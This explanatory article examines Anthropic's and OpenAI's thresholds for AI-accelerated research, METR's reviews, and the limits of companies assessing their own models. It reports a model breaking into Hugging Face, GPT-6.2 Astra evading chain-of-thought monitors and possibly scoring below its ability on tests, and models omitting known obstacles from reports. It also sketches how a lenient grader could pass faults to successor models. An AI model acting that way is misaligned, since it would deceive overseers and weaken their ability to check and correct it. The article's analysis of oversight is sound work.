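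Whether she is right depends partly on the earlier rate used for comparison. METR suspects that its baseline of about 15 points a year on Anthropic's capability index came from an unusually slow period. If Anthropic had once sustained 18 points a year without much help from AI, the recent rate of 29 would be only 1.6 times as fast.

Whether the threshold has been met also depends on whether AI must account for the whole doubling. METR's estimates imply that AI alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast, which would fall short. But the first condition, as Cotra reports it, concerns overall progress, and the second requires only that AI be a plausible cause. Her reading fits that wording better. The threshold also covers a doubling that Anthropic only expects, and Anthropic has told investors it may reach that pace "imminently," which is close to expecting it.

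The formal decision belongs to Anthropic, which has promised its own analysis.

Crossing the threshold probably wouldn't stop Anthropic's training. When the company rewrote the policy in February 2026, it dropped a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Crossing the threshold would mainly change how Anthropic has to argue that its models are safe. So far it has been able to argue that they can't speed up research enough to be dangerous. Once they can, it has to show that they do the research honestly, or that its staff would notice if they didn't.

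### METR's objections in May

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field. METR reviewed this argument in May and found the evidence inadequate.

Besides the weaknesses of the staff survey, METR found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". More seriously, Anthropic's case overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate AI research before it could fully automate it. METR's autumn assessment found that much the same was happening at Anthropic itself.

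METR would probably have rejected the conclusion of Anthropic's report on Opus 4.6 based on the report alone, but accepted it because of evidence that appeared after the model's release. METR's own tests indicated that the model couldn't do the research in key fields, and nobody had publicly reported that it had automated any of them, so Anthropic was probably right about the risk. METR recommended better surveys and other evidence that would show earlier where AI progress was heading.

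### How late the rules could take effect

The drawback of a threshold based on the speed of progress is that speed takes time to measure. Suppose OpenAI's research reaches five times its 2024 pace and the company waits three months to be sure this will last. In those three months, it makes as much progress as it would have in 15 months at the 2024 pace. Similarly, a year of doubled progress at Anthropic amounts to two ordinary years of progress.

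Both companies have partly allowed for this. Anthropic's threshold applies to expected as well as observed progress, and OpenAI's Critical level can also be met by an AI that outperforms human research scientists, which could happen before the pace of progress changes. These provisions help only if someone at the company is willing to act on a forecast, when the evidence is weakest and a delay would be expensive.

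Testing the model itself is faster, but the tests may become less reliable. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested than GPT-6 Astra did. Mowshowitz suspects that it may have scored below its ability on some biology tests, though he doesn't claim that it did so deliberately. If a model did the same on research tests, OpenAI could underestimate its research ability.

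### Companies that assess themselves

OpenAI wrote its framework, runs most of the tests and assigns the ratings. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group may review these decisions and that a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. Both checks are internal to the organisation, which earns money when it releases a model.

Anthropic has a similar conflict of interest, and METR found that the company's public risk report in August understated the speed-up. In February, thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6* supported that model's release but warned that Anthropic's process for judging its models was breaking down and might not give the right answer for Opus 5.

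The companies can reply that they report inconvenient results. OpenAI rated Astra High when it could have argued that the tests were inconclusive. Anthropic gave METR enough access to contradict Anthropic's public account, then agreed to more open review. But outsiders have no power to declare that either company's threshold has been crossed.

Kumari (2026), in *OpenAI urges caution as AI development shows signs of self-improvement*, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, thinks both companies' policies may eventually have to become widely mandated standards. This could involve outside auditors, governments or international bodies.

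### What counts as a sufficient safeguard

The phrase "sufficiently minimize" doesn't commit OpenAI to any particular level of risk, so two people could agree on everything a model can do and still disagree about whether its safeguards meet the requirement. Mowshowitz acknowledges the steps OpenAI took for GPT-6.2 but doesn't expect them to be enough "if it mattered most".

Since the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI has trained its frontier models without live internet access, and it uses teams of its strongest models to look for ways out of the isolated systems. It also requires safety cases, which are structured arguments that a model is safe enough for the next stage. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) describes a monitor that checks a model's internal activity at every token and is meant to raise an alarm within 30 minutes. The monitor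 adds about 20 per cent to the computing required.

OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face, because it had underestimated what the model could do. A company that misjudges a model's abilities may not apply its strongest safeguards, so a better definition of "sufficient" would not have solved this problem. OpenAI has since extended monitoring to all internal uses in which a model has access to tools, so protection depends less on rating the model correctly.

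In August, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework, most of which dated from December 2023, because it no longer fitted the systems the company was building. Rules for a fast-changing technology have to change, but a company that revises them just as its models reach the thresholds can also make them easier to satisfy, so outsiders need to be able to compare the old and new versions.

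### Flaws that reach the next model

Self-improving models pose a risk that most software doesn't, because they can affect how their successors are trained and tested. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 system card describes how a model could alter test results, write unsuitable training data, add security holes to research software or mislead researchers about an experiment. These actions might look normal and do no harm for some time. If they get past the checks, they could undermine both the next model and its safeguards.

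This doesn't require a model that wants to deceive anyone. Suppose a model tends to report that a task has succeeded when it has only partly succeeded:

1. Researchers ask the model to grade thousands of attempts by its successor.
2. It gives some incomplete attempts full marks.
3. Training makes the successor more likely to produce that kind of work and to describe it as finished.
4. The successor then grades the attempts of the model after it, with a lower standard.

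Both GPT-6.2 models were already more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave known obstacles out of their reports, so the first condition is plausible. Nobody has shown that OpenAI's models have passed on such a fault. But a route exists for doing so, since Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training examples for an early version of Opus 4.8 in Anthropic's alignment experiment.

Outsiders could also exploit this route. *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, a 2026 RAND paper by Sarma, Steratore and colleagues, points out that research agents have the same kind of access to a company's most sensitive code, data and models as trusted employees do. An attacker who compromised one of these agents could subtly influence future models without stealing anything.

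People are supposed to catch these faults, but the amount of work to check is growing faster than the number of people checking it. Suppose agents make 1,000 changes to the training software between one model and the next, and one change in a hundred has a subtle flaw. If reviewers check 800 of the changes and notice half of the flaws in them, they remove four of the ten flaws and six remain. If the agents then make 5,000 changes with the same flaw rate and the reviewers still check 800, they again remove four flaws, but 46 remain.

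Thomas Cao, a professor of technology policy at Tufts University, warns in Cybernews' *AI builds its own successors* that engineers can become "rubber stamps" because they can't check agents' work in time. He suggests measuring oversight by how long people take to notice a problem and recognise how serious it is. This measure would be a useful addition to both companies' policies, which focus on what AI can do and how fast it improves.

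AI can do some of the checking, and may be needed for it. Perrigo (2026) reports in *OpenAI's Models Went Rogue. Investigating Them Required More AI* that METR and Redwood Research used an estimated $400,000 worth of OpenAI's models to investigate the Hugging Face incident. The investigators warned that this reliance could weaken their findings. A model that shares training with the one under investigation may miss the same problems or have the same fault.

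OpenAI's monitors can also read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts. In some tests, GPT-6.2 Astra was better than its predecessor at evading monitors of this kind. Monitors that saw both the reasoning and the actions could still catch the sabotage and escape attempts tested. If monitors can no longer catch such attempts, reviewing the finished work will become more important, but people will have time to review a smaller share of it.

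### Improving AI together

In *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence* (2025), Meta researchers Jason Weston and Jakob Foerster propose that developers aim for collaboration instead of autonomy. Developers would train and test models on their ability to do research with people, from choosing the problem to running the experiments. People would also learn from the work and keep a say in its direction. Weston and Foerster argue that this approach would be faster as well as safer, because people and AI are good at different things.

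The 2026 research experiments support the claim about speed for now. Kirgis and colleagues' agents ran hundreds of experiments competently but couldn't tell when to abandon an approach, which an experienced researcher could have decided for them. The proposal's weakness is that this advantage may not last. If agents learn to make such decisions, pausing to consult a person will slow the work, and a company that keeps people involved could fall behind one that doesn't. Collaboration also doesn't guarantee careful review, since researchers can work with an agent all day and still accept code they haven't read.

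An industry-wide rule could reduce that competitive pressure. On 30 November, OpenAI proposed that leading developers adopt shared capability thresholds and show that their safeguards are adequate before crossing each one. According to РБК-Україна's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати*, the first requirement would be adequate monitoring of a model's behaviour. The company says it would rather give up superintelligence than risk losing control of the future.

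OpenAI suggests measuring a model's general ability partly by its perplexity, or how uncertain it is about the next token. A model that gives the right token a probability of one eighth on average has a perplexity of 8, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. Developers can measure perplexity during training, long before they could see research speed change. But it mainly reflects how well a model predicts text, so it could miss gains from better scaffolds or from later training on difficult problems. It also depends on how a company splits text into tokens, so a threshold shared across companies would need an adjusted measure such as bits per byte.

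OpenAI has also called for mandatory public reporting. Sarma and colleagues find that leading developers don't systematically report how much of their research is automated, how much compute goes to AI-directed experiments, or how much of a model's improvement comes from AI-generated ideas. OpenAI and Anthropic have each published some such figures, but they chose what to count and when to publish, and METR's best evidence about Anthropic remains redacted. Mandatory reports with common definitions would let outsiders compare companies and notice an acceleration sooner. An auditor with access to the underlying records would still need to check the reports, because the companies' own models produced some of the figures published so far.
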